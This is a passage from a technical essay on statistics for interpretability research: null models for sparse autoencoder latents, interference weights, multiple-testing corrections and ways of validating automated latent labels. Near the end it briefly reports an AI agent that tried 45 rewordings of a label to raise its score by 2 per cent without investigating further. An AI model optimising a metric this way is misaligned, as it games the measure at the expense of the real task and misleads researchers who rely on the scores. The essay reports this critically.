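The same problem arises with dictionaries and their labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models with random weights. A language model wrote a label for each of 100 latents per dictionary, then used the label to judge whether highlighted tokens in a text activated the latent.

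In many settings, the labels worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation. The labels then scored close to chance, which shows that the test can detect meaningless latents.

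The latents themselves did differ. In the random networks, a latent tended to respond to one or a few tokens, with little change from layer to layer. In the trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. Counting the distinct tokens that activate a latent is therefore an easy first check.

The results also matter for links between latents. If a random network has one latent for "Croatia" and another for "Zagreb", the two will often be active in the same documents because the words appear together. A co-activation link between such latents is evidence about the texts but not about anything the model learned.

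This null is harder to apply to a single link, because a dictionary trained on a random network has different latents, so the original pair has no exact counterpart. The researcher can instead repeat the entire search on the random network and compare the number of striking links, or the strength of the strongest one. If the random network yields just as many, the search is mostly finding patterns in the texts. The result also depends on how the weights are randomised. Heap and colleagues found that random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights gave results closer to the trained model's than its actual starting weights did.

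Comparison with a random network is still a fairly weak test, because even a little training should teach a model which words are common and which often appear side by side. A partly trained checkpoint provides a stricter comparison. If a link is supposed to explain how a model translates French, it should be weak or absent in a checkpoint that cannot yet translate. A link that is already at full strength there may still be necessary for translation, but it can't be the whole explanation. If the link and the ability appear together, that only suggests that the link explains the ability, since many other things change during the same period. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing with partly trained checkpoints but does not include an experiment that does so.

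### Connections that do nothing useful

A virtual weight can be large and really present in the model without doing anything useful. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, show how this happens in a network so small that the correct connections are known. The network has to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them:

$$\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$$

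The virtual weights between the features are the entries of $W^{\top}W$. Ideally, each feature would connect only to itself. But 100 directions cannot all be at right angles in 20 dimensions, so unrelated features are also connected. These unwanted connections are the interference weights.

When Olah and colleagues trained a second network from a different random start, the useful weights were similar in both, but the interference weights were unrelated. A second training run can therefore help tell the two apart, but retraining a large language model is rarely affordable. Looking at the size of the weights takes less computation but is less reliable. In a more realistic version of the toy model, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff separated them. Olah and colleagues describe all these results as preliminary.

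The follow-up study from Anthropic's interpretability team, published in Transformer Circuits Thread, found interference weights in a trained one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers replaced the model's neurons with a dictionary of 4,096 latents and calculated every direct connection among the tokens, positions, latents and outputs. This gave about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the original parameter count, because each connection had its own number instead of sharing the model's 256 dimensions.

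The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", a neurotransmitter, where the last step is to predict "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to the outputs is the one to "utions" mentioned earlier. The model has three paths to its output, and the highest-scoring continuations are "Mrs" on the direct path, "ely" on the attention path and "ATION" on the neuron path. Only "E" gets a fairly high score on all three. Anyone who looked only at the strongest connection on each path would misunderstand how the model predicts "E".

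The researchers used two measures to judge each weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the model's predictions. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to output $j$, it is

$$\mathrm{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source, $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to output $j$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training text. This approximates the difference between the model's predictions with and without the weight, measured in nats, a unit of information.

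The formula shows why a large weight can have little effect. Suppose one weight has size 3 and leads to an output with probability 0.0001, while another has size 1 and leads to an output with probability 0.1. If their sources are equally active, the smaller weight is 100 times as effective.

A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss, its error in predicting the next token, when the researchers remove that weight. A weight is harmful if removing it lowers the loss. "utions" is never the right answer after "IN", so any effect this weight has on predictions is harmful. But the weight is about 1,000 times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", so its effect is tiny. When the researchers ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "E" rose to second, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

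The size of a weight is sometimes a good guide to whether it helps. A latent for Chinese text had its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters, and these weights were helpful. But a latent for word endings in French and other European languages had its largest weights to Arabic script, and these were ineffective or harmful.

In a third case, two connections cancelled out. A latent that responds to new lines in code seemed to get its strongest input from the token's position in the text. But position also reached the latent through attention, with almost exactly the opposite effect, so the sum was roughly constant. Both connections were real, yet position did little to determine when the latent was active.

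Removing the least effective 70 per cent of the model's weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, from about 3.4, and removing 85 per cent raised it by less than 0.1. In a random sample, the most effective weights were helpful, but moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful, so moderate effectiveness does not show that a weight is useful.

In a larger sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 48 per cent were helpful on average, though many by amounts too small to distinguish from zero, and another 13 per cent did nothing. The loss barely rose because most of the removed weights did very little, good or bad, so the small rise does not show that most virtual weights are noise.

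Larger models also have unused connections. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's production models, the same team had earlier found many virtual weights whose two latents were never active together in millions of tokens. Such a weight could easily produce a striking link. The link could be much larger than random directions would predict, and recalculating it would give the same result because the model's weights are fixed. The simplest check is to see whether the two latents are ever active on the same text.

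A safety auditor may still care about a connection that does nothing on ordinary text. One hypothesis is that interference weights help cause adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. Olah and colleagues think interference weights probably matter much less for alignment than useful ones, but say this assumption needs serious scrutiny.

Measuring helpfulness takes a lot of computation. The estimates for the random samples used a billion tokens of text, even though the model was tiny, and doing the same for every weight in a large model isn't feasible. However, Olah and colleagues expect it to be feasible for a small number of weights in a real model, which is all a researcher with one striking link would need.

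## Setting an error rate across all the tests

After choosing a null, a researcher can calculate a p-value for any one link. Testing every pair among 65,536 latents yields about 2.1 billion p-values, so the researcher also has to decide how small a p-value must be for a link to count. Controlling the familywise error rate limits the probability of reporting even one false link, and usually leaves a short list. Controlling the false discovery rate limits the expected share of reported links that are false, and can leave a much longer list.

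As with head motion in brain imaging, neither approach removes links caused by a confound that the null ignores.

### Bonferroni

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For a familywise error rate of 5 per cent and all pairs of 65,536 latents, the threshold is

$$\frac{0.05}{2{,}147{,}450{,}880} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{-11}$$

The correction works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Here that sum is at most 0.05. The bound holds however the tests depend on one another, which is useful because many pairs share a latent.

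Meeting the threshold takes less data than one might expect. In the brain-imaging example, a study of one location needed about 780 participants for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1. A researcher who tests all 2.1 billion pairs needs about 5,700 documents for the same chance of detecting a correlation that strong between two fairly common latents.

Rare latents are harder. The table extends the earlier illustration with 5,000 documents, using an exact test of independence.

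| Documents in which each latent is active | Shared documents needed for an NPMI above 0.6 | Shared documents needed to pass Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 20 | 6 | 7 |

Two latents that are each active in three documents can't pass the threshold even if they always occur together. The researcher can therefore leave out the rarest latents before testing, as long as the choice depends only on how common each latent is and not on which latents it overlaps with. If 10,000 latents remain, there are about 50 million pairs, and the threshold rises to $10^{-9}$.

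Bonferroni is a good choice when a researcher expects a few strong links and plans to discuss each one individually.

### Benjamini–Hochberg

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected share of false findings instead. If a search reports $R$ links and $V$ of them are false, the false discovery rate is

$$\mathrm{FDR} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right]$$

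To keep the false discovery rate below a target $q$, the researcher sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is within its limit, $kq/M$. The researcher then reports the links with the $k$ smallest p-values. Here is an invented example with ten p-values and a target of 5 per cent. The last column is for a stricter version explained below.

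| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Benjamini–Yekutieli limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.035 | 0.0120 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.61 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |

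The fifth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the procedure reports the first five. That includes the fourth p-value, 0.021, even though it is above its own limit. Without any correction, six would count as significant. Bonferroni would keep the two that are below 0.005.

The threshold rises with the number of links that pass. If 6,000 of the 2.1 billion pairs pass, the weakest must have a p-value below about $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$, which is 6,000 times the Bonferroni threshold. Chance alone would produce about 300 links at that level, or 5 per cent of the list. If no link is real, every reported link is false, so the false discovery rate and the familywise error rate are the same, as Benjamini and Hochberg point out. The procedure would then report any links in at most 5 per cent of searches.

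This makes Benjamini–Hochberg suitable for a first screen, when the researcher will test the whole list again and can tolerate some false entries.

### Dependent tests

The original proof assumed independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, proved that the procedure also works under a form of positive dependence, which roughly means that p-values tend to be small together. *Testing Multiple Hypotheses*, a set of university notes on the proof, adds that the newer result doesn't need continuous test statistics. This matters for latents because the number of shared documents is a whole number.

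Pairs of latents may not meet the condition. If two latents are near-copies, their links to a third will rise and fall together, which is positive dependence. But if two latents compete to represent the same texts, more overlap with one can mean less overlap with the other. For such cases, Benjamini and Yekutieli's stricter version divides each limit by

$$c(M) = \sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{i} \approx \ln M + 0.577$$

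For 2.1 billion pairs, $c(M)$ is about 22, so a list of 6,000 links would need p-values below about $6 \times 10^{-9}$. In the table above, where $c(M)$ is only 2.9, the stricter version keeps one link.

Up to rank 22, the stricter version's limits are lower than Bonferroni's. If it reports 22 links or fewer, Bonferroni would report all of them too, with a stronger guarantee. The stricter version is therefore worth using only when the researcher expects many links and can't assume positive dependence.

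The false discovery rate is an average over many hypothetical searches, and dependence between tests also makes the share of false links in any one search less predictable. If a dictionary contains 20 near-copies of one latent, a single coincidence can add 20 false links, so the share may be far above 5 per cent in one search and almost zero in another.

### Comparing with the largest chance link

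A permutation test controls the familywise error rate without a formula for the p-values. It takes five steps:

1. Choose a measure that is comparable for rare and common latents.
2. Find the strongest link in the real data.
3. Shuffle the activations in the way the null requires, for example within each document source.
4. Repeat the entire search on the shuffled data and record only its strongest link.
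5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 $B$ times, and count how many shuffled searches produced a link at least as strong as the real one.

The p-value is that count plus one, divided by $B + 1$, as in the earlier test against random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that this is valid for any number of draws, but that the smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, or about 0.048 for 20 draws and 0.0099 for 100.

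Twenty shuffled searches are therefore enough to test the strongest link at the 5 per cent level, provided it beats the maximum from each of them. They are also enough to test one claim stated in advance. Every other link in the real data that beats all 20 maxima can also go on the list, because each maximum already reflects the whole search.

Testing each pair separately against its own shuffled values would be impractical, because getting a p-value below $2.3 \times 10^{-11}$ would take about 43 billion draws. Even ten separate claims, with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.005, need 199 draws.

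More draws still make the test more reliable. Suppose only 1 in 100 shuffled searches would match the real link. With 20 draws, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one matches and the link fails the test. With 100 draws, the chance of failing at the 5 per cent level is below half a per cent.

The first step is easy to get wrong by ranking pairs by NPMI, which can be high for rare latents that overlap by chance. Suppose a collection of 5,000 documents has 10,000 latents that are each active in five documents. In every shuffled search, about 400 pairs of them will share two documents, which gives an NPMI of 0.77. Two common latents might each be active in 500 documents and share 150 instead of the expected 50. That is about 16 standard deviations above chance, but the NPMI is only 0.31, so the link would fail because the rare pairs score higher by chance. Ranking the pairs by their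 p-value under independence avoids this problem.

Shuffling each latent separately breaks the match between latents that are near-copies of each other, which usually makes the test slightly too strict. For links between two layers, the researcher can avoid this by shuffling one layer's activations across documents as a block, which keeps each document's latents in that layer together.

### Picking the surprising links afterwards

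Suppose a search reports 6,000 links with a false discovery rate of 5 per cent, so about 300 are false. The researcher then picks 150 of the 6,000 because they are surprising. All 150 could be false and the 5 per cent guarantee could still hold, because they would make up only 2.5 per cent of the full list.

This is an extreme case, but the ordinary case is nearly as bad, because real links mostly connect related concepts and false ones connect concepts at random. Suppose that 30 of the 5,700 real links have unrelated labels, compared with 270 of the 300 false ones. That leaves 300 surprising links, of which 90 per cent are false. If the researcher picks 150 of these, about 135 will be false. In general, if $s_1$ is the share of real links that look surprising and $s_0$ the share of false ones that do, the share of false links among the surprising ones is about

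$$\frac{q\,s_0}{q\,s_0 + (1-q)\,s_1}$$

The correction fails here because the thousands of obvious links loosened the threshold for everything else. *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov, 2018) describes the same problem in medicine, where researchers test a gene against thousands of disease codes and then keep only the most specific ones. In the paper's toy example, this filter raises the share of false findings from one in six to one in three.

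The simplest remedy is to fix the labels and the cutoff for label similarity before testing, then correct for multiple tests only among pairs with unrelated labels. If 90 per cent of all pairs have unrelated labels, that leaves about 1.9 billion. For 30 links to pass Benjamini–Hochberg, their p-values must be below about $8 \times 10^{-10}$, which is 180 times stricter than before. At that level, chance produces one or two links instead of 270. This makes the list reliable, but it may leave out some of the 30 real links.

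Some filters depend on the results, such as keeping only the strongest link from each group of near-copies. Katsevich and colleagues developed Focused BH for this situation. For each possible threshold $t$, the researcher applies the filter to all the links with p-values up to $t$, counts how many remain, and estimates the share of false ones as

$$\widehat{\mathrm{FDP}}(t) = \frac{M\,t}{\text{number of links left after the filter}}$$

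The researcher then uses the largest $t$ for which this estimate is at most $q$. The guarantee holds under positive dependence if giving the filter lower p-values or more links never shortens the filtered list. Katsevich and colleagues give a more conservative version for other cases. The filter must still be a rule written down in advance, so picking whatever looks interesting doesn't qualify.

Controlling the familywise error rate avoids the problem. If there is at most a 5 per cent chance that the list contains a false link, the same is true of every subset, however the researcher chooses it. The researcher can also apply the correction after picking links by hand. If 40 of the 150 hand-picked links pass Bonferroni across all 2.1 billion pairs, the researcher can say with 95 per cent confidence that none of those 40 is due to chance, but needs new data to support the other 110.

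### Early use on model predictions

Researchers treated interpretability as a multiple-testing problem before sparse autoencoders became common. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) tests which parts of an input affect a prediction by replacing each part with a plausible substitute. In one photograph of two impalas, the popular method LIME had marked the animal on the left as important. Replacing that animal lowered the probability of "impala" only from 0.904 to 0.898, while replacing the one on the right lowered it to 0.307.

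They also pointed out a problem with testing whether a part has any effect at all. Almost any change to an input changes a neural network's output slightly, so "no effect" is almost always false. They instead tested whether the original output was extreme compared with the outputs for substitutes. The same choice arises when testing latents and links.

### Knockoffs and the 129 "real" latents

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) looked for latents related to sentiment in Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews that people had rated positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, out of 32,768 in one layer's dictionary, and tested them with knockoffs.

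A knockoff is a fake copy of a latent. It has the same statistical relationships with the other latents as the original does, but the researcher creates it without looking at the ratings. The next step is to fit one model that predicts the ratings from all the originals and all the copies, and to compare their coefficients:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

If latent $j$ adds nothing to the prediction, the original and the copy are equally likely to get the larger coefficient, so the sign of $W_j$ is a coin flip. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. The researcher selects latents with $W_j$ of at least $\tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest $t$ that satisfies

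$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

With $q$ at 10 per cent, Enkhbayar selected 129 latents, so at most 11 copies beat their originals by the margin required for selection. Enkhbayar concludes that about 25 per cent of the 512 latents carry real information about the task and that the rest are noise or spurious.

This conclusion is too strong. The guarantee requires copies that match the full distribution of the originals, but Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution with matching averages and correlations. A typical latent is zero on most inputs and never negative, whereas a normal copy is almost never exactly zero and can be negative. Enkhbayar acknowledges this approximation in the abstract but claims in the list of contributions that the guarantee does not assume normality. Because of the mismatch, the actual false discovery rate is unknown. One could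 measure it by generating artificial ratings from a few known latents and counting how many others the method selects.

The preselection is less of a problem. It didn't use the ratings, so it doesn't make the test circular, but it limits the result to the most active 1.6 per cent of the dictionary. Seven of the ten top-ranked latents were active on more than half of the sentences. Enkhbayar acknowledges that the method may miss rare latents, and these are the most likely to produce striking links.

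A latent that fails the test may still have a real association with the rating. Controlling the false discovery rate limits false findings, but it doesn't limit how many real ones the test misses. Knockoffs also test whether a latent helps predict the rating once all the others are known, so two near-copies that both track sentiment can both fail. Enkhbayar interprets the most negative values of $W_j$ as signs of misleading latents, but the method depends on useless latents producing such values by chance.

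The paper also reports that the average $W_j$ of the selected latents was 5.4 times the typical size of $W_j$ among the rest. Enkhbayar selected these latents for their large values, so some gap is inevitable. Selecting the top quarter of random noise would give a ratio of about 2.

Finally, the test measures association with human ratings, and association can't show what the model computes. Enkhbayar lists this as a limitation but calls the selected latents genuine. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show how much a latent's association score can differ from its effect on the model's output. They selected latents by a measure of association, applied Benjamini–Hochberg within each task, then switched the latents off. When Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak", switching off the top-ranked latent barely changed the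 probability of "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd-ranked latent raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

Guo and colleagues chose that example after the main analysis, but the overall results agree with it. A regression on the latent's activity predicted the direction of the effect in only 17 to 35 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 91 to 97 per cent for a gradient. The regression's figures are low partly because it used only the last token, so it often predicted no effect for latents active elsewhere, and these predictions were counted as wrong. Even so, an error rate for associations doesn't carry over to effects.

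### Testing thousands of concepts in survey answers

*Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) uses latents to study texts, so association is the right thing to measure. One application reanalyses an experiment in which 1,033 people explained why someone had joined a campaign against defunding the police. The researchers had varied whether a tweet gave that person an article as "social cover". Carlson ran the answers through Gemma 2 2B and tested whether each of 12,005 latents was active more often in one group than in the other.

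Carlson controls the probability of $k$ or more false findings. With $k = 1$, this is the familywise error rate, and a larger $k$ allows a longer list. To find the threshold, Carlson gives each answer $i$ a random number $\xi_i$ from a normal distribution and computes, for all the latents at once,

$$S^{B} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i\,(X_i - \bar{X})$$

Here $X_i$ holds answer $i$'s contribution to the difference for each latent. Each answer has a single random number shared across all 12,005 latents, which preserves the dependence between the latents. Carlson scales each latent's result by its standard deviation, records the $k$-th largest, and repeats this 10,000 times. The threshold is the value that only 5 per cent of the repetitions exceed.

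With $k = 1$, two latents passed, both about articles. Their frequencies differed between the groups by about 13 percentage points. A plain Bonferroni correction would have picked the same two, since their test statistics were 4.8 and 5.0 and the threshold would have been about 4.6. With $k = 5$, 11 latents passed.

The guarantee allows up to four false findings in the longer list. Carlson draws new conclusions mainly from three of the 11, which respond to prestigious authors, incomplete reading of an article, and words such as "might". All three could be false without violating the guarantee, so focusing on them repeats the problem with hand-picked links on a smaller scale. The proof also applies only in the limit of very large samples, where $n$ is much larger than $\ln^5(pn)$ for $p$ latents. Here $\ln^5(pn)$ is about 1.2 million, but there are only 1,033 answers. The threshold may still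 be accurate, and shuffling which answers belong to which group would be a simple check.

Carlson suggests preregistering the dictionary, so that nobody can try several and report the best. The value of $k$ should be preregistered too. Carlson did not preregister this analysis, but the whole procedure takes minutes on one GPU, so others can repeat it with different choices.

### E-values and stopping early

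Researchers who run interventions often watch the results as they arrive and stop once they look convincing. With ordinary p-values, this increases false positives, as Simmons and colleagues showed for researchers who add participants after checking their results. E-values avoid this problem. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true.

It is easiest to understand as a bet. Suppose a researcher switches off the latent under test on one prompt after another, and does the same with a matched random latent. The null hypothesis is that the two are equally likely to cause the larger drop in the probability of the right answer. The researcher starts with one unit of money and bets 20 per cent of the current total on the latent under test each time, so the total is multiplied by 1.2 when that latent causes the larger drop and by 0.8 otherwise.

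Under the null, the money doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore stop at any time and treat 20 units as significant at the 5 per cent level. If the latent causes the larger drop on 80 per cent of prompts, reaching 20 units takes about 30 prompts. A sign test might need only about a dozen, but its sample size must be fixed in advance.

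Wang and Ramdas adapted Benjamini–Hochberg to e-values in *False discovery rate control with e-values* (2020). Their procedure, e-BH, sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th is at least $M/(kq)$. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) shows that e-BH is the same as applying Benjamini–Hochberg to $1/e$, and that its guarantee holds for any dependence between the tests. The procedure doesn't need Benjamini and Yekutieli's factor of 22.

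*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, 2026) applied e-BH to latents in GPT-2 small, on the task of working out which of two people named in a sentence receives something. Khera tested 89 candidate latents by comparing the model with and without each one, and found six that the task depends on, at a false discovery rate of 5 per cent. Each of the six needed an e-value of at least about 297. Five of them already had published interpretations that fit the task. On artificial data where the right answers were known, the method made no false discoveries in ten runs.

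Knockoffs with a normal distribution found none of the 89, but this may not mean that they are much less sensitive. If Khera also ran them at 5 per cent, with the threshold rule that Enkhbayar used, they could not have reported just six latents. The numerator in that rule is at least 1, so the knockoffs would have had to report either no latents or at least 20.

In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) applies the same idea to the size of an effect. The method gives a range of plausible values that stays valid even if the researcher watches the results come in and uses them to choose the next intervention. On circuits in GPT-2 small, some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support.

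### From single latents to pairs

All three applied studies test single latents against something outside the dictionary. Each could test links between latents with some changes.

| Study | What it tests | Number of tests | Latents found | What to change for pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enkhbayar | Whether a latent helps to predict a human rating | 512 | 129 | Predict one latent from the others |
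| Carlson | Whether a latent is active more often in one group of texts | 12,005 | 11 | Test how often two latents are active together |
| Khera | Whether a task depends on a latent | 89 | 6 | Measure the effect on another latent |

Knockoffs test what a latent adds beyond all the others, so they could filter out a link between vaccines and house prices that a "navigation menu" latent explains, if that latent is among those tested. But the researcher would have to repeat the analysis with each latent as the outcome, and a 10 per cent false discovery rate in every run doesn't guarantee 10 per cent in the combined list.

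For Carlson's method, the 12,005 latents would form about 72 million pairs. With only 1,033 answers, most pairs of rare latents would never be active together, so the method would need many more answers.

Khera's approach fits a claim that one latent affects another. It also takes less compute than testing each pair separately, because switching off one latent shows its effect on every latent in a later layer at once. Two layers with 65,536 latents each have about 4.3 billion pairs between them, and the first link to pass e-BH would need an e-value of about 86 billion. In the betting example, a latent that wins on 80 per cent of prompts would reach that e-value after about 250 prompts. Testing every latent in the earlier layer would take about 16 million runs of the model, plus the runs for the matched controls.

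## Checking the concept labels and the examples shown

A link can pass every test in the previous section and still look surprising only because one of its labels is wrong. Those tests use only activations, so they can't detect a wrong label.

Searching for striking links also concentrates label errors in the results. In an invented example, a search finds 10,000 real links, of which 9,900 join related concepts and 100 join unrelated ones. If 10 per cent of the related pairs have a label bad enough to make them look unrelated, 990 obvious links will seem striking along with the 100 that are, so about 91 per cent of the links that seem striking will be labelling errors. Even if the rate is only 1 per cent, about half will be errors.

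### How labels go wrong

Parkhamchuk and Payne checked by hand how often automated labels fail. They used Delphi, a standard labelling program, to label the first 50 latents of a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, and 19 of the labels failed.

| Problem with the label | Latents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | |
| Describes the input when the latent is about the output | 7 | A latent that anticipates a next word related to applications |
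| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for tokens that end in "u" |
| Unclear or far too long | 3 | 89 words for a pattern that 14 words could describe |

Without the last group, 16 of the 50 labels (32 per cent) were misleading. If errors are independent and occur at that rate, both labels are sound in only 46 per cent of pairs. Because the sample is so small, the true error rate could plausibly be about 20 to 45 per cent.

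One common cause of inaccurate labels is that the labeller sees only the strongest activations. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that these often suggest a clean pattern, while the weaker ones, which make up more than 98 per cent of the total, are much noisier. If a label fits 95 per cent of the strongest 2 per cent of activations but only 40 per cent of the rest, it fits about 41 per cent overall.

Weak activations may have little effect on a model's predictions. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in a Qwen model, its loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. If latents behave similarly, a label based on strong activations describes most of the activity that affects the predictions. But a co-activation link can be based mainly on weak activations, so a researcher should recompute it using only activations strong enough for the label to be reliable.

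A label can also depend on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron, number 221 in BERT's last layer, whose most strongly activating sentences looked like song titles in one dataset but had nothing to do with song titles in another, a set of 58,645 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia. The paper found this to be a general problem in BERT and recommends using several datasets. The problem probably arises partly because every dataset has ten strongest sentences, whether or not it contains what the neuron really responds to. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises the same issue about the recent claims that neurons are easy to interpret.

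Two labels for one latent can differ in breadth even if neither is clearly wrong. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues latents, has two automated labels for a latent in Llama 3.1 8B. One is "John", while the other limits the latent to "John" and close variants such as "Johnson" when they appear in a list of proper names. A link from this latent to a latent for membership lists would be surprising under the first label and obvious under the second.

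The hardest error to notice is absorption, in which a latent stays off for some examples of its concept because another latent already represents the concept there. Training penalises each active latent. Since every mention of London is also a mention of a city, training can reduce the penalty by adding the "city" direction to the "London" latent and leaving the "city" latent off. If the same happens for every famous city, the "city" latent responds only to smaller towns, which might appear mostly in football results. A link between "city" and "football results" would then look striking, although it is really about small towns. Reading the texts that activate the latent can't reveal the problem, because they all mention cities, so the researcher also has to test texts about famous cities.

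### Close counterexamples

Researchers can test a label like any other classifier, by checking how well it predicts which texts will activate the latent. EleutherAI, the research group that developed Delphi, asks that a label identify most of the activating texts and few others. The result depends on which non-activating texts the test includes, and random ones make it too easy.

Suppose a latent responds only to guide dogs, but its label is "dogs". If 1 in 100 random texts mentions a dog of any kind, the label correctly predicts no response on the other 99 and looks nearly perfect. On 100 texts about pet dogs, it would be wrong every time. The 95 per cent that Tigges and colleagues report for their neuron descriptions comes from a comparison with random text, so it may not hold for comparisons with text on related subjects.

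Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, look for sentences that are similar to the activating ones but do not activate the latent. They found that these close negatives expose wrong labels more effectively. They also write labels in several parts, so that one label can cover a latent with more than one meaning, and revise them step by step. EleutherAI uses a related method, taking its harder counterexamples from texts that activate similar latents.

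The most useful counterexamples to a surprising link are texts that contain one concept without the other. To test a claimed link between a "Croatian" latent and an "emoji" latent, a researcher can run Croatian texts without emoji through the model. If the "Croatian" latent stays off, its label should have been something like "informal Croatian messages", and the link is much less surprising.

Researchers can also try to activate a latent with text that lacks the concept. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested latents that seemed to represent reasoning by inserting associated tokens into other text and having a language model write counterexamples. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, concludes that dictionaries can favour simple cues that merely accompany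 reasoning. A link between such a latent and an unrelated concept might only show that both occur near words like "therefore".

These tests are better for refuting labels than for ranking them. Parkhamchuk and Payne gave an agent tools to test its own labels, and it once made 45 attempts at rewording a label to gain 2 per cent without investigating further. Labels by human experts scored 58 per cent at identifying activating texts, compared with 85 per cent for Delphi's. For one latent, the label "the phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5 per cent, while an expert's label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59 per cent. The experts may have written some poor labels, but Parkhamchuk and Payne think the scoring also penalised careful qualifications. A high score doesn't show that the model learned the concept either, since Heap and colleagues found that labels often scored about as well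 for random networks as for trained ones.

### The "John" neuron

Seven of the 19 failed labels described a latent's inputs when its effect on the output would have been more informative. Input-based labels can make a neuron seem mysterious, as with the one Shone and Dunlap found for both John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of this neuron (number 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) is based on inputs and does not mention John. Anyone who looked only at the inputs might conclude that the model associates hacking with scripture.

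The output gives a simpler explanation. If $a$ is the neuron's activation, $\mathbf{w}$ the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream and $\mathbf{u}_j$ the direction that raises the score of token $j$, the neuron's direct effect on that score is roughly

$$\Delta_j \approx a\,(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{u}_j)$$

The prompt changes only $a$, so if $a$ has the same sign for the password cracker and the Gospel, the neuron pushes towards the same tokens for both. One of these tokens is "John", the right answer in both cases, so the link is real, but it comes from a name that two unrelated things share.

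The sign of the activation is easy to overlook. In Llama models, a neuron's activation can be negative because it is the product of two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron adds $-\mathbf{w}$. A researcher who looked up the tokens that $+\mathbf{w}$ promotes would get the ones this neuron suppresses.

Shone and Dunlap read the output vectors with the J-lens, which uses averaged gradients to translate a direction inside the model into tokens. This translation can contain errors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions in the text add noisy gradients to the average. Their improved version of the J-lens also filters out spurious tokens.

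Researchers can also cherry-pick the explanation. A long list of promoted tokens will often contain something that connects any two prompts, so the common factor needs its own test. If "John" is the right explanation, the neuron should contribute little when the model has to name the author of the third Gospel or a password cracker with a different name, but it should be active for unrelated facts whose answer starts with "John". If the neuron reflects a real association between hacking and scripture, it should show the opposite pattern.

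Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. So when a neuron's inputs seem unrelated, it makes sense to check its output for a common factor before concluding that the model connects the two topics. The same check works for latents, using the decoder direction.

### The programmer and the homemaker

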